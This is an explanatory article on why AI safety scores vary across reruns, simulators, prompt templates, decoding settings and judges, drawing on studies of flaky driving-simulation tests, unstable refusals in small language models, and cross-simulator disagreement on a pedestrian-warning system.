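# Reproducibility of AI safety scores across simulators and evaluation harnesses

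## What does a safety score depend on besides the system being tested?

A safety score is a number that summarizes how an AI system behaved in a set of tests, such as the share of simulated drives that ended without a violation or the share of harmful requests that a chatbot refused. Developers publish these scores in the documentation for new models, auditors cite them when advising on deployment, and regulators have begun to accept them as evidence in risk assessments. The score depends partly on the system under test, which may be a model, driving system or robot controller. It also depends on the virtual world or set of questions the testers chose, how they presented it, and their rule for telling safe from unsafe. Other reasonable choices can change the result substantially, though readers tend to take the score as a fact about the system itself. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*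 (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) calls benchmark scores "protocol-dependent measurements rather than intrinsic model properties".

Agreed methods for making these choices are still new. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice inviting comments on draft guidance, the US standards institute NIST described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

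### Testing a car or a robot in simulation

Engineers test driving systems in simulation because staging dangerous traffic on a real road is expensive and can hurt people. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, describes the usual sequence. A test starts with a scenario, which describes the road, the weather and what the other road users will do, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. Software called a simulator then builds this scene in a virtual world and puts the driving system in charge of one car. The simulator feeds sensor data to the system and carries out the system's actions.

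The test then runs in a loop. The simulator produces what the car's cameras and laser scanner would register, and the driving system outputs throttle, brake and steering commands. The physics engine, the part of the simulator that computes motion, contact and friction at each time step, calculates where everything is a moment later, and the simulator produces new sensor data from there. In CARLA and MetaDrive, the two simulators that Osikowicz and colleagues study, each round of the loop covers 0.05 seconds, so a two-minute drive contains 2,400 rounds. Each round starts from the state the previous one left, so a tiny difference in friction or in a camera image can grow into a different drive.

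A robot arm goes through the same loop, with joint commands instead of steering. Contact matters even more here, because whether a gripper holds a cup or lets it slip depends on how the physics engine models friction.

When the car reaches its destination or time runs out, a set of rules determines whether the recorded drive passes or fails. The CARLA rules in the study cover eleven kinds of infraction, including collisions, running red lights and driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic. The MetaDrive rules cover only four, because its simpler worlds contain no pedestrians or stop signs. A tester may also tolerate a certain number of violations. A pass therefore means something different in the two simulators, regardless of how their physics compare.

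The rules can hide variation as well as create it. If a car takes two slightly different paths on two runs but jumps the red light on both, the test fails twice and the result looks stable. A flaky test is one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails even though nobody has changed it. Some of the randomness behind flaky tests is deliberate. Simulated drivers may choose their actions at random to imitate real traffic, and fixing the random seed makes them repeat those choices. The rest can come from the game engine underneath the simulator, which runs many calculations in parallel and does not guarantee their order, even when the seed is fixed.

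Cross-simulator replication checks a simulated result by running the same test scenarios on the same system in a second simulator. This can take a lot of work because a system written for one simulator may not run in another. Osikowicz and colleagues used a different driving system in each simulator because TransFuser++, which its developers wrote for CARLA, cannot run in MetaDrive without substantial adaptation. The sensor models, data formats and interfaces all differ. Anyone who writes an adapter then has to show that it did not cause any difference in the results.

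### Testing a language model

For a language model the starting point is a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or requests (its items) together with a way of scoring the answers. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, and Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, both hold a group of models fixed and vary the conditions of the test. Between them they use seven well-known sets of items:

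- BBQ: multiple-choice questions that test for social bias.
- TruthfulQA: questions that invite a popular falsehood, as a test of truthfulness.
- XSTest: harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, with truly unsafe ones for contrast, as a test of needless refusal.
- OR-Bench: further harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.
- ToxiGen: statements about minority groups, as a test of whether a model recognises implicit hate, the kind that uses no slurs.
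- CrowS-Pairs: pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, as a test of which the model treats as likelier.
- Sycophancy items: opinion questions that put social pressure on the model to agree with the user.

One item in *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a girl and a boy who stay behind after a maths lesson to talk to the teacher, then asks who is bad at maths. The options are the girl, the boy, and some version of "unknown", which *BBQ* words in ten ways so that the test does not depend on one word. The text gives no grounds for choosing either child, so "unknown" is both the correct answer and the unbiased one. A longer version of the item adds a sentence that shows who is bad at maths, so the correct answer is one of the children.

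The evaluator first puts each benchmark question into a prompt template, which is the fixed text and layout around the question. A template may include an instruction to answer with a single letter, an instruction to reason before answering, or a few solved examples. There is no standard template. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that four public code libraries use four different templates for the same science benchmark. An evaluation harness is the code that loads a benchmark, prompts the model, collects its outputs and computes the score. A published harness is called an evaluation package. Three packages that many laboratories use are lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect AI.

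The prompt may go straight to the model or through a scaffold, which is code that gives the model tools, several steps or helper agents. Gringras compares direct prompting with three scaffolds. In the first, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and calling simple tools. In the second, the same model is given different instructions to criticise its first answer, which it can then revise once. In the third, map-reduce, the model splits the task into sub-questions, answers each one separately and combines the results. When the task is a multiple-choice question, the sub-questions can easily leave out the answer options, so the model answers an open question instead.

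Whether the scaffold counts as part of the system being tested or part of the test setup depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The scaffold is part of the product for a company that sells a coding agent, but someone comparing two bare models needs to hold it constant.

Sources use "harness" and "scaffold" inconsistently. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) identifies three senses of "harness": the scripts that run ordinary software tests, the suite that runs a model against benchmark tasks, and the layer that controls an agent while it works. Others call this last layer a scaffold. *Harness Engineering* (2026) treats the two words as near-synonyms in practice, and the full title of *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) uses "harness choice" for the same thing. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) defines scaffolding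 as the instructions and tool descriptions and the harness as the loop that calls the model, but acknowledges that well-known products call all of it a harness. The safest usage, close to that of Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, is "evaluation harness" for the code that runs and grades the test and "scaffold" for the code that turns a model into an agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) separates the two in the same way in its software, so that one harness can run many scaffolds.

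A safety score also depends on decoding, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text. A model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely fragment, while sampling draws one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely fragments. The four libraries in Epoch AI's comparison have default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. Outputs can vary even at temperature zero because the company serving the model may group requests into different batches each time, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes.

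The evaluator must then decide whether the output is safe. For multiple-choice questions, a short program can extract the chosen letter. Alternatively, the harness can skip text generation and take the option to which the model gives the highest probability. Li and colleagues point out that the first method scores an answer the model produced, while the second scores its ranking of fixed candidates.

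Scoring free text usually requires a judge, a model or classifier that decides whether an output counts as safe. Judges apply different standards. For example, of the five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell examine, one instructs its judge to flag any response that raises an ethical concern, while another counts a response as unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details. A vague but willing answer to a harmful request could fail the first and pass the second. When testers try to elicit harmful output, they usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a given grading rule counts as successful, so this rate also depends on the judge's standard.

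Human grading has the same problem. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) read every response themselves and still needed a category for partial refusal, such as a reply that calls killing time at the airport unsafe and then suggests some ways to do it. Graders could defensibly count such a reply as either a refusal or help, but the model looks overcautious only if they count it as a refusal.

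The last step is to combine the results of repeated attempts, and the score also depends on how the evaluator does this. Suppose an agent behaves safely on 75% of attempts at a task, and the evaluator runs three independent attempts. The evaluator could correctly report 75% as the average rate of safe behavior, about 42% (0.75³) as the chance that all three attempts are safe, or about 98% as the chance that at least one is.

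A configuration is one complete set of these choices, from template and decoding settings to scaffold and scoring rule. The number of possible configurations grows quickly. Li and colleagues allowed four templates, three decoding settings, three quantities of solved examples and two scoring routes, one based on text and one on probability. The probability route works only with greedy decoding, so it has 12 configurations, while the text route has 36. That makes 48 ways to run one benchmark, even without a scaffold or judge.

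### Ten answers and two scoring rules

An invented example shows how much the extraction step alone can change a score. A model has answered ten BBQ-style items, and the safe choice for each is option C, "cannot be determined". The evaluator scores the saved outputs without rerunning the model. One sensible rule takes the first letter after the word "Answer" and marks the item wrong if there is none. Another takes the last such letter, because a model that reasons aloud may correct itself, and accepts the wording of an option if there is no letter.

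| Saved output | Number of answers | First-letter rule | Last-letter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer: C" | 5 | safe | safe |
| "It cannot be determined." | 2 | unsafe | safe |
| "Answer: A. No, the text doesn't say. Answer: C" | 1 | unsafe | safe |
| "Answer: C. If I had to guess, Answer: A" | 1 | safe | unsafe |
| "Answer: A" | 1 | unsafe | unsafe |
| **Safety rate** | 10 | **60%** | **80%** |

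The gap is 20 percentage points (pp), the difference between the two percentages, and none of it comes from the model. Gringras combines the two rules by reading the last answer but counting an unreadable one as wrong. On these ten outputs that again gives 60%, but from a different set of six answers.

Suppose a second model always replies with a bare letter and picks C seven times out of ten. It scores 70% under either rule, which makes it the safer of the two models under the first-letter rule but the less safe under the last-letter rule. When a change in configuration switches which of two systems scores as safer, the result is called a ranking reversal. Real extraction code can also contain outright errors. Gringras found that a faulty text pattern had produced a large, spurious gap, and caught it only by reading the raw responses next to their scores.

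### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

Measurement science has long distinguished repeatability from reproducibility. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility*, a teaching page from a French institute, gives the standard definitions. Under repeatability conditions, the procedure, operators, instrument and location stay the same, and the measurements follow one another within a short time. Under reproducibility conditions, things like the location and the operators differ. In AI, a score is repeatable if the same system in the same configuration gets it again when someone reruns the test, and reproducible if the same system gets it in another simulator, with another template, or through another package. AI papers often blur the two terms. For example, Osikowicz and colleagues use "reproducibility" for identical reruns in a single simulator.

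A score can be repeatable without being reproducible. The ten saved answers above would score 60% every time under the first rule. Disagreement between two configurations does not by itself show that either is wrong. One may contain a bug, or both may work as intended but measure different things, such as when one judge checks for ethical concerns and another checks for usable instructions.

Whether a score is reproducible is separate from whether it is valid, meaning that it tracks safety in use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes construct validity, which is whether a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure, from external validity, which is whether results under test conditions carry over to the real world. If a simulator gives tyres too much grip, a car that slides on wet roads could pass every run, and a second simulator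 with the same flaw would give the same result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks, which can return a stable score while leaving out part of what they are meant to cover. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found recurring problems in how the benchmarks defined their subject, chose tasks and scored them. These problems undermine the claims based on the results.

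In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, so a developer may be publishing a stable "bias" score that mostly reflects how well the model reasons.

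## Does the same test give the same result when it is run again?

The same test often gives a different result when it is run again. In a widely used driving simulator, more than 40% of a standard set of scenarios gave different results over ten identical runs. Small language models refused some harmful requests on one attempt and answered them on the next. Totals over many tests vary much less than individual results. A few runs can therefore be enough to estimate an average but far too few to find out whether the system ever fails a particular test.

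### Why simulators vary between runs

Many driving simulators are built on game engines. CARLA, for example, uses the Unreal Engine. Game developers want smooth play and have little reason to make the same inputs produce exactly the same outcome twice. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reviews the sources of variation between runs and measures it in CARLA.

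A game engine repeats a cycle in which it reads inputs, updates the physics and draws the scene. Many games set the length of each physics step to the time the last frame took. When the computer is busy, the steps get longer, and a braking car stops in a slightly different place. Drawing can also lag behind the physics, so that a driving system reacts to an outdated scene. Testers can avoid the first problem by fixing the step length, as Chance and colleagues did.

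Parallel execution is harder to control. It can change the order of calculations from run to run, and because computers round their results, a different order can give a different answer. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Two runs differ because the order changes, though people often blame the rounding itself. Chance and colleagues point out that rounding errors repeat exactly if the program, hardware and order of operations stay the same.

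In one experiment, cars and pedestrians followed preset routes through a T-junction 1,000 times for each of six scenarios. No driving system was involved, so all the variation came from the simulator and the computer it ran on. The researchers also ran other software to load the computer, and calculated how much each road user's position varied across the runs. They had decided in advance to tolerate a standard deviation of up to 1 cm.

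The worst spread between repeated runs in CARLA was 3 cm when two cars passed without touching, 31 cm when they collided, and 59 cm when a car hit a pedestrian. Scenarios with only pedestrians varied by less than a billionth of a millimetre. When the researchers excluded everything after a collision and every run in which the machine was more than 75% busy, all six scenarios stayed within 1 cm. On a lightly loaded machine, CARLA repeated the approach to a crash quite precisely, but not the aftermath. A real driving system may vary more than these preset cars because it reacts to its surroundings, so a centimetre's difference can lead to a different manoeuvre.

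Rare deviations are easy to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs matched almost perfectly and three were off by more than 10 cm. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 100 runs would have a 74% chance of seeing no deviation that large.

### How often driving tests change their result

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) distinguish soft flakiness from hard flakiness. Both are based on a fitness value, which measures how close the car came to breaking a requirement, for example by its smallest distance to another vehicle. Soft flakiness is the difference between the highest and lowest fitness values over repeated runs. Hard flakiness means that the verdict changes because the fitness value meets the pass mark in some runs but not in others.

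Suppose a car's smallest distance to other traffic in each of five runs is 2.0, 1.6, 1.9, 0.8 and 1.7 metres, and the test fails only at zero. The soft flakiness is 1.2 metres, and the test is not hard flaky. If the car touches another vehicle in a sixth run, the soft flakiness rises to 2.0 metres and the test also becomes hard flaky.

Amini and colleagues generated 1,000 random tests for each of five combinations of simulator and driving system, except the slowest, Transfuser, which got 100. They ran each test ten times. The table shows the share of tests whose verdict changed.

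| Simulator and driving system | Staying in lane | Distance to vehicles | Distance to fixed objects | Reaching destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver on an empty one-lane road | 1% | – | – | – |

The usually quoted range for hard flakiness, 1% to 74%, comes from the worst requirement in each row. But the rate also varies within a single simulator. In CARLA, the lane-keeping verdict changed in 1% of tests with one driving system and 40% with another. In BeamNG, the same driver's rate fell from 67% to 1% when the researchers removed the traffic and used a simple road, though they also measured lane-keeping slightly differently in the simpler tests.

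A high share of soft flaky tests can mean that every test varied by a similar, tiny amount. This is because Amini and colleagues counted a test as noticeably soft flaky if its variation exceeded 5% of the largest variation in any test of the same kind. They summarise the result as 4% to 68% of tests, but their full results go up to 98%, for Transfuser's distance to its destination. The largest variation on that measure was only 0.08, and no verdict changed.

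Discarding runs in which the simulator obviously malfunctioned would not fix most of the 40 flaky tests that two of the researchers watched on video. Only one test showed something physically impossible, a street that vanished from under the car. In 11 others, a vehicle behaved wildly, for example by spinning on the spot. The remaining 28 showed ordinary driving with different outcomes, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others. Discarding the runs from these 28 tests would remove real evidence about the driving system.

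Flakiness also distorts comparisons between methods for finding failures. When Amini and colleagues searched at random for tests in which Pylot came too close to other vehicles, they found 19 when they ran each candidate once and 66 when they ran each one ten times and kept the worst result. In a perfectly repeatable simulator, the extra runs would not have found any more failures.

Osikowicz and colleagues later tested a more recent version of CARLA with TransFuser++, a leading driving system for that simulator. They used Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 routes, each about 150 metres long with one hazard, and ran every route ten times. They called a route flaky if the violation count for any requirement differed between runs. Of the 220 routes, 96 (43.6%) were flaky, and 46 of those produced three or more distinct results. This definition is broader than hard flakiness because it counts a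 run with one collision and a run with two as different, even though both fail, so the 43.6% is not directly comparable with the percentages in the table.

In one of the worst scenarios, another car cuts in on a three-lane motorway. In some runs, that car sped ahead and swerved into TransFuser++'s lane, causing a severe crash and a failed test. In others, it was still behind at that moment, and the cars bumped at lower speed and drove on. The same scenario file therefore gave TransFuser++ a different problem each time.

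In MetaDrive, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky, but the simulator might be less consistent with TransFuser++. The MetaDrive tests used a small three-layer neural network that reads laser distances instead of camera images, on automatically generated roads with simpler traffic. Osikowicz and colleagues say they are not comparing the two simulators.

They also recorded everything the driving system observed and did, and compared the recordings from two runs of each scenario. The similarity fell below 10% within 12 seconds in CARLA, but was still 95.4% after two minutes in MetaDrive. The CARLA figure makes the runs seem more different than they were, because it is the product of the similarities of all the individual observations and actions. There are 480 of these in 12 seconds, so an average similarity of 99.5% brings the product down to about 10%.

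To find the cause, the researchers looked for the first point at which two recordings differed. In CARLA all 220 scenarios diverged, 217 of them by the third observation. In MetaDrive only 71 of 1,500 scenarios diverged, 58 of them at the first or second observation. These early divergences suggest that the cause is how the simulators set up a scene, and that a better start-up procedure could make CARLA much more repeatable. But once the driving system receives different inputs, the method cannot show whether it would also have varied on identical ones.

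The number of violations varied much more for some requirements than for others. Across the 96 flaky CARLA scenarios, its standard deviation averaged 0.47 for driving too slowly and 0.32 for hitting other vehicles. A scenario with one collision in half the runs and none in the other half has a standard deviation of 0.5. Every other requirement averaged below 0.1, and the counts for running stop signs never changed. CARLA's results are therefore repeatable for stop signs but much less so for collisions, which matter more. A known fault in how this version of CARLA detects collisions may partly explain the difference.

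### How much comes from the driving software?

The driving software itself can produce variation. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo has separate modules for tasks such as perceiving obstacles, predicting their movements and planning a route. Each module runs at its own pace and sends messages to the others.

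Eight test-generation tools produced 6,158 scenarios, of which 658 ended in a collision. When researchers ran those scenarios nine more times, any one rerun reproduced between 564 and 598 of the collisions, but only 471 (72%) recurred every time. If all the collisions had been equally likely to recur, only about a third would have recurred in all nine reruns. Most of the collisions were therefore reliably reproducible, and the inconsistency was concentrated in the other 187.

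Huai and colleagues then tested the planning module alone. They recorded the messages between modules, worked out which ones the planner had used at each moment, and fed them back to it. It reproduced about 97% of its 231,463 original plans exactly. When the researchers reran the whole scenario, only about 0.5% of the plans matched exactly on average. The planner is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output, but the timing of its inputs varies between runs. For example, a new position reading may arrive just before or just after the planner starts its calculation.

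This fits with the CARLA results because the two set-ups connect the car and the simulated world differently. CARLA and TransFuser++ take turns, so slow software is unlikely to miss an update, whereas Apollo runs in real time. Apollo's modules would also run asynchronously in a real car, so some of its variation is a property of the product under test, unlike variation in how CARLA sets up a scene.

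*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes three systems whose behaviour varies between runs for different reasons. A lift controller uses a randomised search to assign lifts to passengers, so its decisions vary even in a fully repeatable simulator. A small wheeled robot varies mainly because of its simulator and the timing of its messages. A robot arm runs on GR00T N1.7, a model that turns images and instructions into movements and generates each action from random noise. Fixing the random seed could make a test of the lift or the arm more repeatable, but the tester would then see only one sample of behaviour that will vary in use.

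In one flaky Apollo scenario, the car had to get around a stationary vehicle near a traffic light. In 16 of 20 simulations it pulled in behind another waiting car, and in the other four it cut that car off and hit it. If the true failure rate is 20%, two runs will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), and the car will pass ten runs in a row 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

Rerunning only the failed scenarios makes a system look safer than it is. If each of 100 scenarios fails in 20% of runs, about 20 would fail the first time, and only about 4 of those would fail again. A developer who dismissed the other 16 as glitches would count only 4 failures. About 16 of the 80 scenarios that passed the first time would also fail if they were rerun.

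### Refusals that change from run to run

A language model's output varies between runs mainly because the software usually picks words at random. Fixing the random seed should make those choices repeat. The temperature determines how much difference the seed can make, because the software divides the model's raw score for each possible next fragment of text by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities.

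Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has a 90% chance of starting its reply with a refusal and a 10% chance of starting with "Sure". At temperature 0.7 the chance of "Sure" falls to about 4%, and at 0.3 to less than 0.1%. At temperature zero the model should always refuse. The first few words strongly affect the rest of the reply, because the model continues from them.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this changes the outcome. He gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 attempts. The next table shows the share of requests whose label changed when only the seed changed.

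| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Many of these changes were between refusal and partial help, which some evaluators would treat as the same thing. Over all 20 attempts, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label. That drops to 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

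The instability was also concentrated in requests where the harm is debatable. Larsen looked more closely at Llama 3.1 8B, using a different judge, and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. He sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough, but the differences are large.

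The overall refusal rate varies much less between seeds than the labels for individual requests do. Labels changed the most for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, where about 7% differed from the most common label for the same request. If requests vary independently, the model's refusal rate over all 876 requests should have a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point between seeds, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out. Evaluators can reduce this further by averaging over seeds. Li and colleagues averaged every sampled score over five seeds, so little of the variation they report comes from the seed.

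Larsen tested four small, older models, so his results do not show how often the largest current models switch between refusing and complying when given the same harmful request again.

### Why output can vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text with all five seeds for only 73% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 18%, even though decoding is greedy and the seed should have no effect. Most of the differences in wording did not affect whether the model refused, but some did.

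The cause resembles the one in game engines. A language model adds up a very large number of rounded products to score each possible fragment, and a graphics processor divides these sums into pieces. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists three reasons why the result can change: rounding that depends on the order of addition, batches whose size depends on how many other requests the server is handling, and parallel calculations that do not always run in the same order. The errors are tiny and usually harmless. But when two fragments have nearly equal scores, an error can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

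The judge can add further variation. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same response all five times to 154 of the requests, but Larsen's judge, which he had left at its default temperature of 1, still gave mixed labels for 9 of them. So at least 9 of the 81 changes he recorded for that model at temperature zero came from the judge alone.

People often store a model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16 so that it fits on cheaper hardware. This lower numerical precision changes the model itself slightly, so the effect on scores does not average out over reruns. Li and colleagues compared 54 pairs of scores that differed only in this precision. The median difference was 1.7 percentage points, but the largest was 20.7, for Yi-1.5-9B on XSTest with one template and probability-based scoring. The order of the three models stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons. The effect is usually small, but an evaluator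 cannot assume that it will be small for a particular model and test.

Several providers may host the same open model with different precision, hardware and software, and customers often cannot see these choices. A score obtained through one provider's interface may therefore not hold for another's. Providers also limit what testers can control. Rabanser and colleagues could not set the temperature of the reasoning models they tested and had to use the providers' defaults.

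### Agents that take many steps

An agent has more chances than a chatbot to diverge between runs, because each action affects what it sees next. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and file handling, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model tried each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

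The researchers measured what they call outcome consistency by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the success rate over the five runs, and averaging the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. For a known success rate, this equals one minus twice the chance that two runs disagree. The 20% failure rate in the Apollo example gives 1 − 2 × 0.32, or 0.36 again. With only five runs, the measure somewhat overstates consistency, since an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average about 0.2 instead of 0.

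Consistency was low for every model, and newer models were not reliably better. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The agents tended to take similar kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. A safety auditor who reads only one log may therefore not see how the agent typically works, even when the final result is the same.

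These figures describe success at ordinary tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about safety. Rabanser and colleagues measured safety separately on τ-bench, using a judge model to check for violations such as wrong charges or unauthorised changes. The newest models committed violations less often. The researchers left this result out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare but disastrous action.

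### How many reruns are needed?

A score can vary between runs, and whether that matters depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose a benchmark has 100 independent scenarios and the system fails each one 20% of the time. The pass rate from one run of the benchmark has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Averaging ten runs reduces that to about 1.3 points, which is good enough for many purposes.

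A system with an 80% chance of passing each of 100 scenarios has the same expected average score as one that always passes the same 80 and always fails the other 20. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this point in asking the US standards institute to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. Developers can investigate 20 fixed failures, but they have much less information to work with when the failures change from run to run. Over ten runs, the system with fixed failures would pass 80 scenarios in all ten, while the other would pass only about 11 in all ten.

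Rare failures of a single test are much more expensive to find:

| True failure rate | Chance that two runs disagree | Chance that ten runs all pass | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 32% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 10% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 2% | 90% | 299 |

Even if a system passes a test ten times in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

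Simulation is slow, so the recommended number of runs tends to be modest. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest a pilot check of at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each, which takes about 25 hours if each run takes five minutes. They recommend more runs for scenarios that produce many different results. Amini and colleagues tried to save time by training classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test was soft flaky. On three of their set-ups, the classifiers scored 82% to 96% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A tester could use such predictions to choose which tests to rerun.

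For language models, Larsen recommends one sample per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. He bases this on how often the label from a smaller sample of Llama 3.1 8B's responses matched the majority label across all five seeds. At temperature zero, a single response matched 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1, a single response matched 90.3% of the time and a sample of three matched 94.8% of the time.

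These numbers probably make small samples look better than they are, because each sampled response also counts toward the majority it is compared with. More importantly, the majority is often the wrong target for a safety test. If a model refuses a dangerous request three times and complies twice, the majority label is "refusal", and a single sampled refusal counts as correct. An evaluator who cares about the two harmful replies should report the share of unsafe replies, and needs enough attempts to estimate it.

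This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent and the conditions representative. Ten consecutive runs on an idle computer may agree with each other without showing what happens on a busy one, as Chance and colleagues found when they loaded their machine. Someone who plans to test on a busy server should do at least some of the reruns there.

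## Do two driving simulators agree on which tests a car fails?

A car can fail different tests in two driving simulators even when its overall failure rate is almost the same in both. When researchers ran the same tests of a pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, only about a third of the failures in the first recurred in the second, while about 90% of the failures in the second recurred in the first. Some researchers now test in several simulators at once and trust only the failures that recur. This method removes many false alarms, but it can also remove real failures, and its developers have so far checked it only against other simulators.

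### A pedestrian-warning system in two simulators

*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) tested PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians. PeVi monitors a rectangular warning area in front of the car. A simulated sensor reports where nearby objects are and calculates the time to collision, which is how long the car and the object would take to meet if neither changed its speed or direction. When an object is in or very near the warning area and the time to collision is short, PeVi uses the camera image to decide whether the object is a pedestrian, and warns the driver if it is. PeVi does not brake, so a test can end in a collision even when the system works correctly.

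The two simulators were PreScan, from Siemens, and Pro-SiVIC, from ESI Group. An earlier study had tested PeVi in PreScan. Moving the tests to Pro-SiVIC took considerable work during a two-month research visit, though PeVi stayed the same. The researchers kept the scene as simple as they could so that the two versions would match. One car drives on a straight road and one pedestrian crosses from the right, with no buildings and no pedestrian shadows. Only five numbers change between tests: the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates.

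A genetic algorithm chose these numbers. It ran a group of ten tests, then combined and slightly altered the most dangerous ones to make new tests. It looked for tests in which the car and the warning area each came close to the pedestrian and the time to collision was short. Each search lasted 150 minutes and produced ten final tests, so the 40 searches in each simulator gave 400 tests per simulator.

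Borg and colleagues call a test critical if the car comes within 1 metre of the pedestrian or the time to collision falls to half a second or less. A safety violation is a critical test in which PeVi fails to detect the pedestrian. All 800 tests were critical in the simulator that produced them. Safety violations made up 229 of the 400 PreScan tests (57.3%) and 236 of the 400 Pro-SiVIC tests (59.0%).

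These percentages come from different tests, and the search had tailored each set to one simulator. To compare the simulators directly, the researchers ran each set in the other one:

| Result in the original simulator | Result in the other simulator | PreScan tests run in Pro-SiVIC | Pro-SiVIC tests run in PreScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | Violation | 78 | 212 |
| Violation | Critical, but PeVi detects the pedestrian | 45 | 0 |
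| Violation | Not critical | 106 | 24 |
| Pedestrian detected | Violation | 38 | 0 |
| Pedestrian detected | Critical, pedestrian detected | 114 | 64 |
| Pedestrian detected | Not critical | 19 | 100 |
| **Total** | | **400** | **400** |

In Pro-SiVIC, 78 of the 229 PreScan violations (34%) recurred, while 212 of the 236 Pro-SiVIC violations (90%) recurred in PreScan. Tests from PreScan had an overall violation rate of 57.3% in PreScan but 29.0% in Pro-SiVIC. Tests from Pro-SiVIC had a rate of 59.0% in Pro-SiVIC and 53.0% in PreScan. The similar rates of 57.3% and 59.0% show that the search works about equally well in both simulators, but not that the simulators agree about PeVi.

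When the PreScan tests were rerun in Pro-SiVIC, the original result hardly helped to predict the new one. PeVi committed a violation on 34% of the tests it had failed in PreScan and on 22% of those it had passed.

### Why failures recurred mostly in one direction

A violation requires both a close encounter and a missed pedestrian, and the simulators can disagree about either. In the other simulator, 125 of the 400 PreScan tests and 124 of the 400 Pro-SiVIC tests no longer produced a close encounter. However, 106 of those 125 PreScan tests had originally been violations, compared with only 24 of the 124 Pro-SiVIC tests.

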